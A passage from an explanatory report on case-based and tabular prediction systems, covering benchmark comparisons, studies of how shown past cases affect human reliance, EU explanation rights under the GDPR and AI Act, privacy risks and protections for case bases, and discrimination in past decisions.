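The foundation models use their default settings, and the other methods are tuned ensembles. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network already trained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

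LightGBM would be expected to beat plain nearest neighbours on about 92% of datasets, but to beat ModernNCA on only 56%. As *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) explains, ModernNCA learns an embedding and then averages the outcomes of the neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. On the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number, it ranks slightly above all three kinds of boosted trees. So plain nearest neighbours are less accurate mostly because of how they compare cases, not because they predict from cases.

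The foundation models are well ahead of both. Kumo-Tabular is expected to beat ModernNCA on 97% of datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that every method in the top ten was either a foundation model or an automated system that selects and combines models. The lead seems smaller in medicine. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models were among the five best on 88 datasets, tree-based methods on 57, and simple classical methods on 41.

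These results weaken Rudin and colleagues' 2021 claim that most methods predict about equally well on tabular data. Even EBM, an interpretable model that adds up readable curves, one for each attribute, would be expected to predict worse than LightGBM about 70% of the time. But a benchmark with fixed data can't test their argument that interpretable models help people find and correct mistakes.

The benchmark also leaves out the conditions that suit case-based reasoning best. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets with fewer than 500 training examples, so the gait study would have been too small to include. No expert designed the distance for any of the datasets. The tuned entries are also less interpretable than a single nearest-neighbour model, because an ensemble combines several sets of neighbours and has no single list of cases to show.

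### Foundation models that vote over past cases

Some foundation models work rather like case-based systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them, all older than the current leaders, on 49 classification datasets. The predictions of one, TabPFNv2, closely follow a weighted vote of the labelled rows, and a handful of rows usually get most of the weight. Making all the weights equal reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, so the model depends on choosing the right rows.

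Another model, TabICLv2, was 86.4% accurate. When the researchers used its embeddings to find the five nearest rows and predicted by a vote among them, accuracy was 85.6%. A developer could therefore build a system that predicts from five real cases and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

As with other learned embeddings, a doctor couldn't find out why the model rated the five cases as similar. TabICLv2 also processes the rows together with their outcomes, so a row's embedding depends on the other rows in the table. Correcting one patient's record could change which patients are closest to a new patient, even if the corrected record isn't among the closest.

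The simple weighted vote doesn't work equally well for every model. Replacing the full TabPFNv2 model with the vote lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, so the rows with the most weight don't fully account for its predictions. Biloš and colleagues also found no simple rule that reproduced TabICLv2's predictions of numbers, such as days in hospital.

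## What people gain from being shown past cases

Giving up even a little accuracy to predict from real cases is worthwhile only if people gain something from seeing them. Studies often mix four possible gains:

| Possible gain | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|
| People like the explanation | Ask them how clear, convincing or trustworthy it is |
| People can predict what the system will do | Give them new queries and ask what the system would answer |
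| People decide better | Compare their decisions with the right answers, with and without the explanation |
| People rely on the system only when it is right | Check separately whether they follow right predictions and reject wrong ones |

An explanation can make people's decisions more accurate without helping them catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time. If an explanation persuades the doctor to accept every prediction, the doctor's accuracy rises to 90%, but the doctor also accepts every mistake the system makes.

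*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of AI explanations in medical imaging. Among those that measured each outcome directly, 76% found that explanations helped understanding, 73% that they increased trust and 68% that they improved decisions. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found that they did, and two found harm. Clinicians' opinions can also be unreliable, as in one study where 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations.

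### Which past case to show

Suppose a system predicts that a 75 kg man who drank 10 units of alcohol over 3 hours is above the legal limit for driving. It could show any of these invented drinkers:

| Type of case | Weight | Alcohol | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 74 kg | 10 units | 3 hours | Over |
| Nearest with a different outcome | 75 kg | 7 units | 4 hours | Under |
| Stronger support for the prediction | 80 kg | 9 units | 3.5 hours | Over |

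The 74 kg man is almost identical to the man in the query, but being lighter, he was slightly more likely to be over the limit. The man who drank 7 units is the *nearest unlike neighbour*, and his case shows roughly how much would have to change for the answer to change. The 80 kg man was heavier, drank less and drank over a longer time, yet he was still over the limit, so the man in the query very probably is too. The result model of legal precedent works the same way.

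A nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar real case with a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual explanation may show an invented case. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) argues that an explanation should ideally cover why one outcome occurred and not another, which similar cases with the same outcome don't do by themselves.

The best type of case may depend on the problem. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) describes a study in which Doyle and others used a hand-written formula to pick cases closer to the point where the decision changes. People preferred these to the nearest cases for decisions about admitting patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but not for blood alcohol. Doyle's team suggested that it was less obvious in the medical problem which decision each attribute supported.

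### Counterexamples made explanations less convincing

Gates and colleagues tested four ways of presenting a case. They analysed the answers of 89 people, each of whom entered the details of 12 pub visits. The system predicted whether each drinker was over the limit and showed one of the following:

- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences
- the nearest case with the same comparison in words
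- the nearest case and the nearest unlike neighbour, as a counterexample.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. The type of display affected all three ratings. In the table, η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the display accounts for. The last column shows how much higher participants rated the case with a comparison table than the case with a counterexample.

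| Rating | η² | p | Difference, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 0.071 | under 0.001 | 0.12 to 0.68 points |
| Convincingness | 0.055 | 0.002 | 0.09 to 0.66 points |
| Trust | 0.052 | 0.004 | 0.07 to 0.56 points |

The nearest case alone also beat the counterexample on convincingness and trust. Adding a comparison to the nearest case made no significant difference.

Gates and colleagues had expected the counterexample to help, and it may have. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, though participants weren't told which, and people were right to find the explanation less convincing when the prediction was wrong. Doyle's team had found that counterexamples made little difference overall but were useful when people thought a recommendation was wrong. Participants in Gates's study gave ratings but didn't make their own decisions, so we can't tell from it whether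 the counterexample helped them spot mistakes.

The researchers also compared a system that took all the details at once with two that made the search for a case more visible by asking questions one by one. Ratings didn't differ significantly. Gates and colleagues infer that people may not think a decision is badly explained just because the similarity measure is opaque. This is convenient for developers, but users may feel well informed when they can't check why the system chose a case.

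Asking people to predict the system's answers tests their understanding more directly. In another blood-alcohol study that Gates and colleagues describe, counterfactuals helped people do this slightly better than causal explanations did.

### Similarity learned from people's judgements

A neural network can consider two pictures similar when people don't. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to bring the two closer together. They showed people recruited online a reference picture and two others, and asked which of the two looked more like the reference. They collected 4,000 answers about butterflies and moths and 2,000 about chest X-rays, then trained a network to reduce

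loss = λ × classification error + (1 − λ) × sum of max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

Here r is the reference, a is the picture people chose, b is the other picture, and d is the distance between embeddings. The second part is zero when b is at least 1 farther from r than a is. With λ set to 0.5, the network learns both to classify and to match people's similarity judgments.

Other participants then classified new pictures. They saw one labelled example from each class but not the network's prediction. These are the shares they got right:

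| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in each class, new network | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest in each class, ordinary network | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in predicted class, furthest in the other, new network | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The ordinary network classified 97.5% of the butterflies and moths correctly by itself, but the nearest examples in its embedding helped people less than random examples did. An embedding that predicts very well can therefore be poor for choosing which cases to show people.

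People's opinions barely reflected this difference. When they compared the two networks' nearest examples from the predicted class, they judged the new network's examples closer only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray result was not significantly different from chance. Much of the benefit may have come from the examples of the other class.

The last row of the table shows why more accurate decisions don't prove that people are better at judging when to rely on the model. Showing people a close example of the predicted class and a distant example of the other class pushes them towards the prediction. Their accuracy rose because the prediction was nearly always right, but the same method would push them towards the wrong answer whenever the network made a mistake. Liu and colleagues used it only to test the embedding, and warn that in practice it would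 probably cause overreliance and may be unethical.

The participants had no medical training, and the ordinary X-ray classifier was right 97.3% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. A radiologist might also judge similarity by signs that laypeople miss. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, point out that the image that looks most similar is not necessarily the closest match in disease and severity.

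### Clinicians who saw prototypes

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation from an adapted ProtoPNet, which showed similar parts of training images.

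The researchers defined reliance as a clinician moving their estimate closer to the model's. They counted this as appropriate if the model was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate, and also counted ignoring a less accurate model as appropriate. For example, if the true age is 30 weeks, a clinician who first said 26 should move towards a prediction of 29, but a clinician who first said 30 should not.

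| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The prediction had a very large effect on the error, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.47 (the difference between the averages divided by the spread between people). Adding prototypes had a *d* of 0.26, which was not significant. The ten individual results imply that the prototypes reduced the error by an average of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5-day reduction to a 1.7-day increase. The study can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm. The only significant effect of adding prototypes was the rise in confidence.

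Individual results also varied widely around the average. Six clinicians improved with the prototypes, by up to 7.1 days, while four got worse, by up to 4.6. Those who said the explanations helped tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would. One participant couldn't see why some explanations came from fetuses of completely different ages. The ages differed because Nicolson and colleagues had let each prototype count towards several ages.

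The clinicians always saw the prototypes last, so practice may explain some of the change. Sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye, so they were beginners at this task. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, less than the clinicians were even with its help.

### What clinicians say they prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four explanations of a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. One explanation showed three similar past patients. The clinicians liked it least for clinical use, although more of them said it increased trust than said so about two of the other three. They most often preferred reasons written by a language model. The study measured only opinions, and the researchers had removed examples with obvious errors.

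*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared feature scores, rules and counterfactuals that borrowed values from other patients. The 39 nurses and physicians reported gains in trust and understanding from all three, and feature scores had the most significant effects. But the model rated all five test patients as high-risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk, so the study can't show whether the clinicians would have rejected a false alarm.

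Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations gave the most consistently positive results in their review. Only 11 of the 51 studies fall into this category, which covers invented counterfactuals and prototypes as well as past cases. The strongest of these had 118 participants, but they were not experts, and a generative model produced the counterfactual images. In the study closest to ordinary case-based reasoning, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases.

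### Loan decisions by laypeople

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a larger comparison with 288 people recruited online. Each person decided on eight loan applications with no AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four explanations (the three nearest past applications, feature scores, a rule or counterfactuals). The prediction was wrong for three of the eight applications.

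No explanation improved accuracy significantly at the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. Feature scores multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 1.4 (a log-odds of 0.34, *p* = 0.035) and counterfactuals by about 1.5 (0.39, *p* = 0.015). The nearest applications had no detectable effect. However, participants saw the AI's predictions for these applications, not the actual outcomes, so they couldn't learn from them that the AI had been wrong about similar people.

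A later analysis split the results by whether the AI was right. The log-odds for counterfactuals were 0.87, with a change of −0.84 when the prediction was right. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals sometimes confused people when the AI was right. But if they coded their model in the usual way, counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions and made almost no difference when predictions were right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). Designers would want that kind of reliance, but the analysis was exploratory and used invented applicants rather than past ones.

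The AI's stated confidence affected whether people followed its predictions much more than any explanation did. High confidence multiplied the odds of following a prediction by about 3.4. Yet among these eight applications, two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the other four.

### A real case can support a wrong prediction

Overreliance on an AI system usually means accepting its output when it is wrong, or letting it make a decision it shouldn't. Past cases can encourage overreliance because they are real and easy to picture. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients most similar to a new one had a complication. The system could support a prediction of a complication by showing one of those 20, or a prediction of no complication by showing one of the other 80. Either case would look like good evidence, but the doctor couldn't learn from it that the risk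 was about 20%.

Hou and Wang's system had this problem because it showed only patients whose outcome matched the prediction. A system that predicts by nearest-neighbour vote can avoid it by showing every case counted in the vote, including those whose outcome differed from the prediction.

Experiments have had mixed results on how much examples contribute to overreliance. In an earlier study of stock trading that Cau and Spano describe, people accepted wrong but confident predictions more often with examples than with feature scores or rules. In a study of income predictions, examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, while feature scores tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues report that prototypes and concept scores raised six clinicians' confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

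People can also gain a lot from similar cases when they have to draw their own conclusions. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, nine readers raised their accuracy on skin lesions from 62.2% to 84.9% when they saw similar images. Most would have done better by following the majority vote of the six retrieved images, which would have been right 89% of the time, but the two best readers beat it. *Mind the gap*, a review of image retrieval in radiology, warns that even a very similar case can mislead if nobody has reliably confirmed its diagnosis.

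### Opposing cases and outcome counts

One remedy, used by Liu and colleagues, is to show the nearest case for each outcome without a prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe a related "judicial" design, which gives clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a study of only ten people, it improved accuracy and helped clinicians judge when to trust the system. Results from Gates and colleagues suggest that users may like such displays less, so a developer who chooses a display by user ratings could reject the safer one.

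Showing one case for each outcome can also make the outcomes look equally likely. If 95 of 100 similar patients recovered without a complication, a doctor who sees one patient with a complication and one without could badly overestimate the risk. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a few nearby examples can distort people's impression of the data.

It would help to add a count of outcomes among the similar cases, which the coloured points in Rabobank's fraud display show at a glance. The count should include the number of patients, not just a percentage. If complications followed in 2 of 10 similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 3% to 56%. For 20 of 100, the same percentage, it runs from about 13% to 29%, although the larger group will include less similar patients. None of these studies compared displays with and without a count, so its effect on decisions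 is unknown.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that show how certain the model is. Having doctors write down their own choice first encourages them to consider the evidence, and it also keeps independent decisions in the case base. The loan study shows that relying on stated certainty is dangerous, because people follow a confident prediction whether or not the confidence is justified.

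### How far results from laypeople apply to experts

Laypeople are easier to recruit for studies than doctors, but they usually have more to learn from an example. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, three novices diagnosed lung diseases from CT scans. Their accuracy rose from 18%, 28% and 44% when working alone to 84%, 82% and 90% with a system that found similar images. The system also included a textbook, which may account for some of the improvement.

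In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, eight radiologists gained much less accuracy from a similar system. They were right 42.2% of the time with it and 34.7% without it, a difference that was not quite significant (*p* = 0.083), but they read the scans 31% faster with it. The two studies used different scans and diagnoses, so experience may not be the only reason the accuracy gains differed.

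Experts can gain the most from seeing similar cases, as specialists did in the study of 16 readers that Ud Din and colleagues describe. An expert may notice that two patients differ in an important way, or know which of several similar cases to ignore. A test on laypeople can show that a display is confusing. But to learn whether the display helps doctors catch a system's mistakes, researchers have to show doctors some wrong predictions and see whether the doctors reject them.

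## Accountability, contestation and privacy

The 78-year-old in the hospital example went home after ten days, three days later than the original forecast of 6.9. If the family had booked a carer for day seven and asks what went wrong, someone has to work out where the forecast came from. An auditor can do this if the system keeps a short log:

| Entry | For this forecast |
|---|---|
| Query | Age 78, medium frailty, planned surgery |
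| Case base | Patients A to E, as recorded that day |
| Weights | Age 0.3, frailty 0.5, surgery 0.2 |
| Cases used | B (similarity 0.88, 5 days) and C (0.825, 9 days) |
| Nearest case not used | A (0.735, 11 days) |
| Adaptation | None |
| Forecast | 6.9 days |

The log has to include the version of the case base because the hospital later stored this patient as case H. An auditor who reran the query now would get the patient's own record as the best match.

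Suppose the auditor checks B and C against the original files and finds that C is miscoded. Without C, the two nearest cases are B and A, and the forecast becomes

(0.88 × 5 + 0.735 × 11) / (0.88 + 0.735) = 7.7 days

The bad record therefore explains 0.8 of the three missing days, and the auditor has to look elsewhere for the rest.

Correcting C is sometimes better than deleting it. If C's frailty was actually high, correcting it lowers C's similarity to 0.575, and the forecast is again 7.7 days. But if a clerk typed 9 days instead of 19, C is still a good match, and the corrected forecast is 11.8 days. Deleting C would then discard evidence that patients like this one can stay a long time, so deletion makes most sense when nobody can find the right value.

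The auditor can also search the log for every other forecast that used C and recalculate it. This finds all the affected forecasts only if C affects just the forecasts it is retrieved for. C is the oldest of the five patients, so if the system rescales ages using the lowest and highest on record, deleting C would change every age similarity. If the hospital has calculated weights or adjustments from its cases, it has to recalculate those too.

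### Removing one patient from a neural network

If a neural network had made the forecast, C's influence would be mixed with that of every other patient in the network's numerical settings. Retraining the network without C removes that influence, but it can take a lot of computation. Training also usually involves some randomness, so the new forecast may differ for reasons unrelated to C. To isolate C's effect, a developer might have to train several networks with C and several without, then compare the average forecasts of the two groups.

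To reduce computation, a developer can split the training data into parts, train a separate network on each and combine their forecasts. Only the network trained on C then needs retraining, but each network has data from fewer patients. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing C without retraining, though retraining is the surest way to check the estimate.

A case-based system with a learned embedding has some of the same difficulty, because its network was trained on C too.

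Deletion can also conflict with accountability. European law gives people a right to have their data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. If patient C had their record erased and the log held a copy, the hospital might have to erase the copy too. Nobody could then reconstruct the 6.9-day forecast for the family that had complained about it.

### A customer refused a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers at least decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. When such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can also ask for a human to intervene, give their view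 and contest the result.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

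A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. Such a check could require other people's data, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how to protect that data.

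The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It also required the agency to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

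If a company believes that an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Whether similar cases would be enough

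Suppose a lender's case-based system automatically refuses a loan, and the lender shows the applicant three similar past customers who failed to repay. These cases probably wouldn't satisfy the GDPR by themselves, because the applicant still wouldn't know which of her data the system had compared or how much each item counted. The lender could add that the system compared her income, debts and payment history with those of past customers, and that payment history counted most, but it wouldn't have to give her the distance formula.

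Under official guidelines that the Court cites, "real, tangible examples" should illustrate the significance and consequences of the processing. The Court treats these as separate from the logic involved, so the guidelines do not call for showing cases to explain that logic.

The words "actually applied" matter when cases are used to explain a black box's decision. If a neural network refused the loan and a twin system found the three customers afterwards, a lender who presented those customers as the basis for the refusal would be describing a procedure it hadn't applied.

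However, the Court's suggestion about different data doesn't require any cases. The hospital can illustrate it by changing one fact about the 78-year-old at a time and running the forecast again:

| Change | Nearest cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | B and C | 6.9 days |
| High frailty instead of medium | A and E | 13.3 days |
| Emergency surgery instead of planned | C and E | 12.0 days |
| Aged 62 instead of 78 | B and C | 6.7 days |

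The patient can see that frailty and the type of surgery mattered much more than age here. A developer could produce the same kind of table, without the middle column, by changing the inputs to a neural network. So a company doesn't necessarily need a model that is interpretable by design to comply with the judgment.

The middle column also lets the patient ask whether A and E are fair comparisons. But judging that requires seeing other people's records, and the Court lets the authority or court decide who gets access to such data. A refused applicant might therefore get the summary while only an official sees the cases. The official could still use the cases to check whether the summary is true, the kind of check the expert in Vienna had wanted.

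### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

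The right still applies when a human makes the final decision. Showing similar cases might explain some of the main elements of the decision, but not the system's role in it. A lender would also have to say, for example, that seven of the ten most similar customers had missed payments, and that a loan officer had reviewed those cases and agreed with the refusal.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this may limit the article's practical effect, since the GDPR already has an equivalent. Credit applicants may have other routes too. La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, people in France who are refused credit after an automated analysis can ask for an explanation and a human review.

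On the wording of the law, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. However, it moved the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as high-risk, and so whether anyone can use the right.

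Systems on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt from the EU AI Act unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Adding new cases to a case-based system every day probably wouldn't count as a design change, but replacing its similarity measure might. A bank could therefore go on using an older case-based system for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

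### What retrieved cases reveal about other people

A case-based system deliberately shows people's records, whereas a neural network can accidentally reveal training data it has memorised. Removing the names from the records may not hide who the people are. A neighbour who knows that an 80-year-old had an emergency operation at this hospital could recognise patient C and learn C's frailty and length of stay.

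Someone with access to the system could also copy the case base by sending it invented queries. Three queries are enough to reveal all five patients. The forecast for the 78-year-old shows B and C, changing the frailty to high brings up A and E, and a query for a 60-year-old with high frailty and emergency surgery brings up D and E.

Hiding the cases doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an attacker sees only the forecast of 6.9 days, but knows the weights, the descriptions of B and C, and that B stayed 5 days. The attacker can work backwards:

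C's stay = (6.9 × (0.88 + 0.825) − 0.88 × 5) / 0.825 = 8.9 days

Stays are whole days, so C stayed 9. A hospital that publishes its weights to be accountable makes this attack easier.

Merely knowing that a person is in the case base can reveal private information. If a clinic treats only one disease, anyone who finds a patient's record in its case base learns the diagnosis, even if every other field is hidden. A similarity of exactly 1 can reveal that a person is in the case base, because it usually means that someone with the same description is stored there.

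### What it costs to hide them

One protection is to make records less precise until each description fits at least *k* people, which is known as *k-anonymity*. (This *k* is different from the number of neighbours.) Putting ages into ten-year bands wouldn't protect C, who is the only patient in their eighties. To make every description fit at least two of the five patients, the hospital could hide age and surgery and keep only frailty. B and C would then share one description, and A, D and E would share the other.

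Another protection is to add random noise to the forecast. *Differential privacy* gives this a precise meaning. Take any two case bases that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible outputs. The system satisfies the definition if

probability with one case base ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

where a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose the hospital caps recorded stays at 30 days and forecasts the simple average of the *k* nearest. Changing one record can move that average by up to 30 / *k* days, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of 30 / (*k* × ε). With two neighbours and ε = 1, the noise averages 15 days, which makes the forecast useless. With 100 neighbours it averages 0.3 days, but the hospital would need many more patients, and the hundredth might not be very similar.

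The table compares these protections for the 78-year-old, and for the same patient with emergency surgery:

| What the doctor sees | Planned surgery | Emergency surgery | What someone who knows B's stay can learn about C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two nearest records | 6.9 days | 12.0 days | 9 days, from the screen |
| The forecast alone | 6.9 days | 12.0 days | 9 days, by calculation |
| Records grouped by frailty | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 9 days, the only other stay in the group |
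| Average with noise, ε = 1 | Off by about 15 days | Off by about 15 days | Very little |

Grouping has barely changed the first forecast, but it has cut five days from the second because the system can no longer distinguish an emergency from a planned operation. Grouping still doesn't protect C from someone who knows B. Larger groups would help, but they would remove more detail. Noise protects C much better, but every new query weakens that protection, and the hospital can't display real records alongside the forecast without losing the guarantee.

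The hospital could instead create *synthetic* cases, invented patients with the same general patterns as the real ones. If the system predicts from real patients and displays synthetic ones, the display doesn't show the basis of the prediction. If it predicts from the synthetic patients, the display is accurate, but an auditor can't check an invented patient against a hospital file. A program that generates synthetic patients can also reproduce an unusual real patient's record almost exactly.

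It may be more practical to calculate the forecast from the full records but limit how much of them each person sees. The treating doctor could see rough ages and the type of surgery, an auditor could see everything, and the patient could see a summary. This keeps the forecast accurate, but someone could still calculate C's stay from it, so the hospital would also need to limit the number of queries and watch for unusual ones.

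### When consistency repeats discrimination

Treating like cases alike, a common defence of reasoning from past cases, is fair only if the earlier cases were decided fairly. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 70% of men and 40% of women with the same finances. If a system compares applicants by sex as well as finances, and follows the majority decision among 101 similar past applicants, it will approve almost every man and refuse about 98% of women, widening the gap from 30 percentage points to almost 100.

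If the bank removes sex from the comparison and half of the past applicants were women, about 55% of each applicant's neighbours will have been approved. The vote will then usually favour approval for both sexes. But an attribute correlated with sex, such as a career break, could restore the gap. The system would also still treat the old decisions as correct, although they were partly the result of prejudice.

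The bank might prefer to predict repayment rather than the officers' decisions. It knows whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If officers approved only women with exceptionally safe finances, the case base would contain little information about ordinary female applicants.

A judge can distinguish a precedent, and a higher court can overrule one. A case-based system needs a similar way to limit the influence of past cases. The bank could mark refusals it now considers discriminatory, so that the system no longer counts them in a vote. Marking them instead of deleting them would let auditors still find the evidence of what the bank did.

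Stored cases make this kind of discrimination easier to show. An auditor can look for a man and a woman with matching finances but different decisions, and compare their files. Such a pair is more concrete evidence than a difference in average approval rates, though one pair proves little because the files may leave out a legitimate reason for the different decisions. The auditor can also change the sex listed on an application and see whether the prediction changes, but that test works on a black box too.

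To find discrimination by ethnicity, an auditor usually has to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. A rule that the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026 lets organisations process such data only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, so a bank couldn't use this rule to keep ethnicity as a permanent field in each stored case. The rule doesn't require organisations to look for bias when they only use a high-risk system, or when the system isn't high-risk.

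### Who answers for the weights

Someone who objects to a weight of 0.5 for frailty can ask the surgeon who chose it to explain why. The surgeon might answer that frail patients recover more slowly, and the objector could test that against the hospital's records. If a program calculated the weight, the objector would need to ask the developer who chose the data and the measure of success. The developer may know how the program arrived at 0.5 but not whether the weight makes medical sense.

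Even when a weight has a name attached to it, there may be nobody who can explain it. A group's agreed rating may be a compromise that none of its members would defend. Experts also may not know how a formula will use their numbers, as with the Singapore formula that squared the clinicians' ratings.

A numerical weight can also make a moral choice look like a measurement. How much age affects recovery is mostly a medical question, but how much it should count when two patients need the last intensive-care bed is a moral one, which a surgeon has no special authority to settle. A weight of 0.3 for age would look the same in a system that predicts recovery and in one that allocates beds. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they are also a choice. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted CK's data equally may have sounded neutral, but it didn't explain why those data should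 count at all.

The hospital could record who set each weight, why, on what evidence, and whether anyone disagreed. It could also publish how other reasonable weights would change the forecast. A patient can learn more about how much the choice of weights matters from the three-day gap between the forecasts from the hospital's two sets than from the weights themselves. For choices such as the intensive-care bed, patients and the public should have a say before the system is in use, since one patient's complaint is unlikely to change the weights for everyone.

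The experts shouldn't take all the blame, because the hospital decides whether to use the system, what to use it for and whether staff may overrule it. Under both the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that controls the data or uses the system, so a hospital can't fulfil it by giving a patient the surgeon's name.
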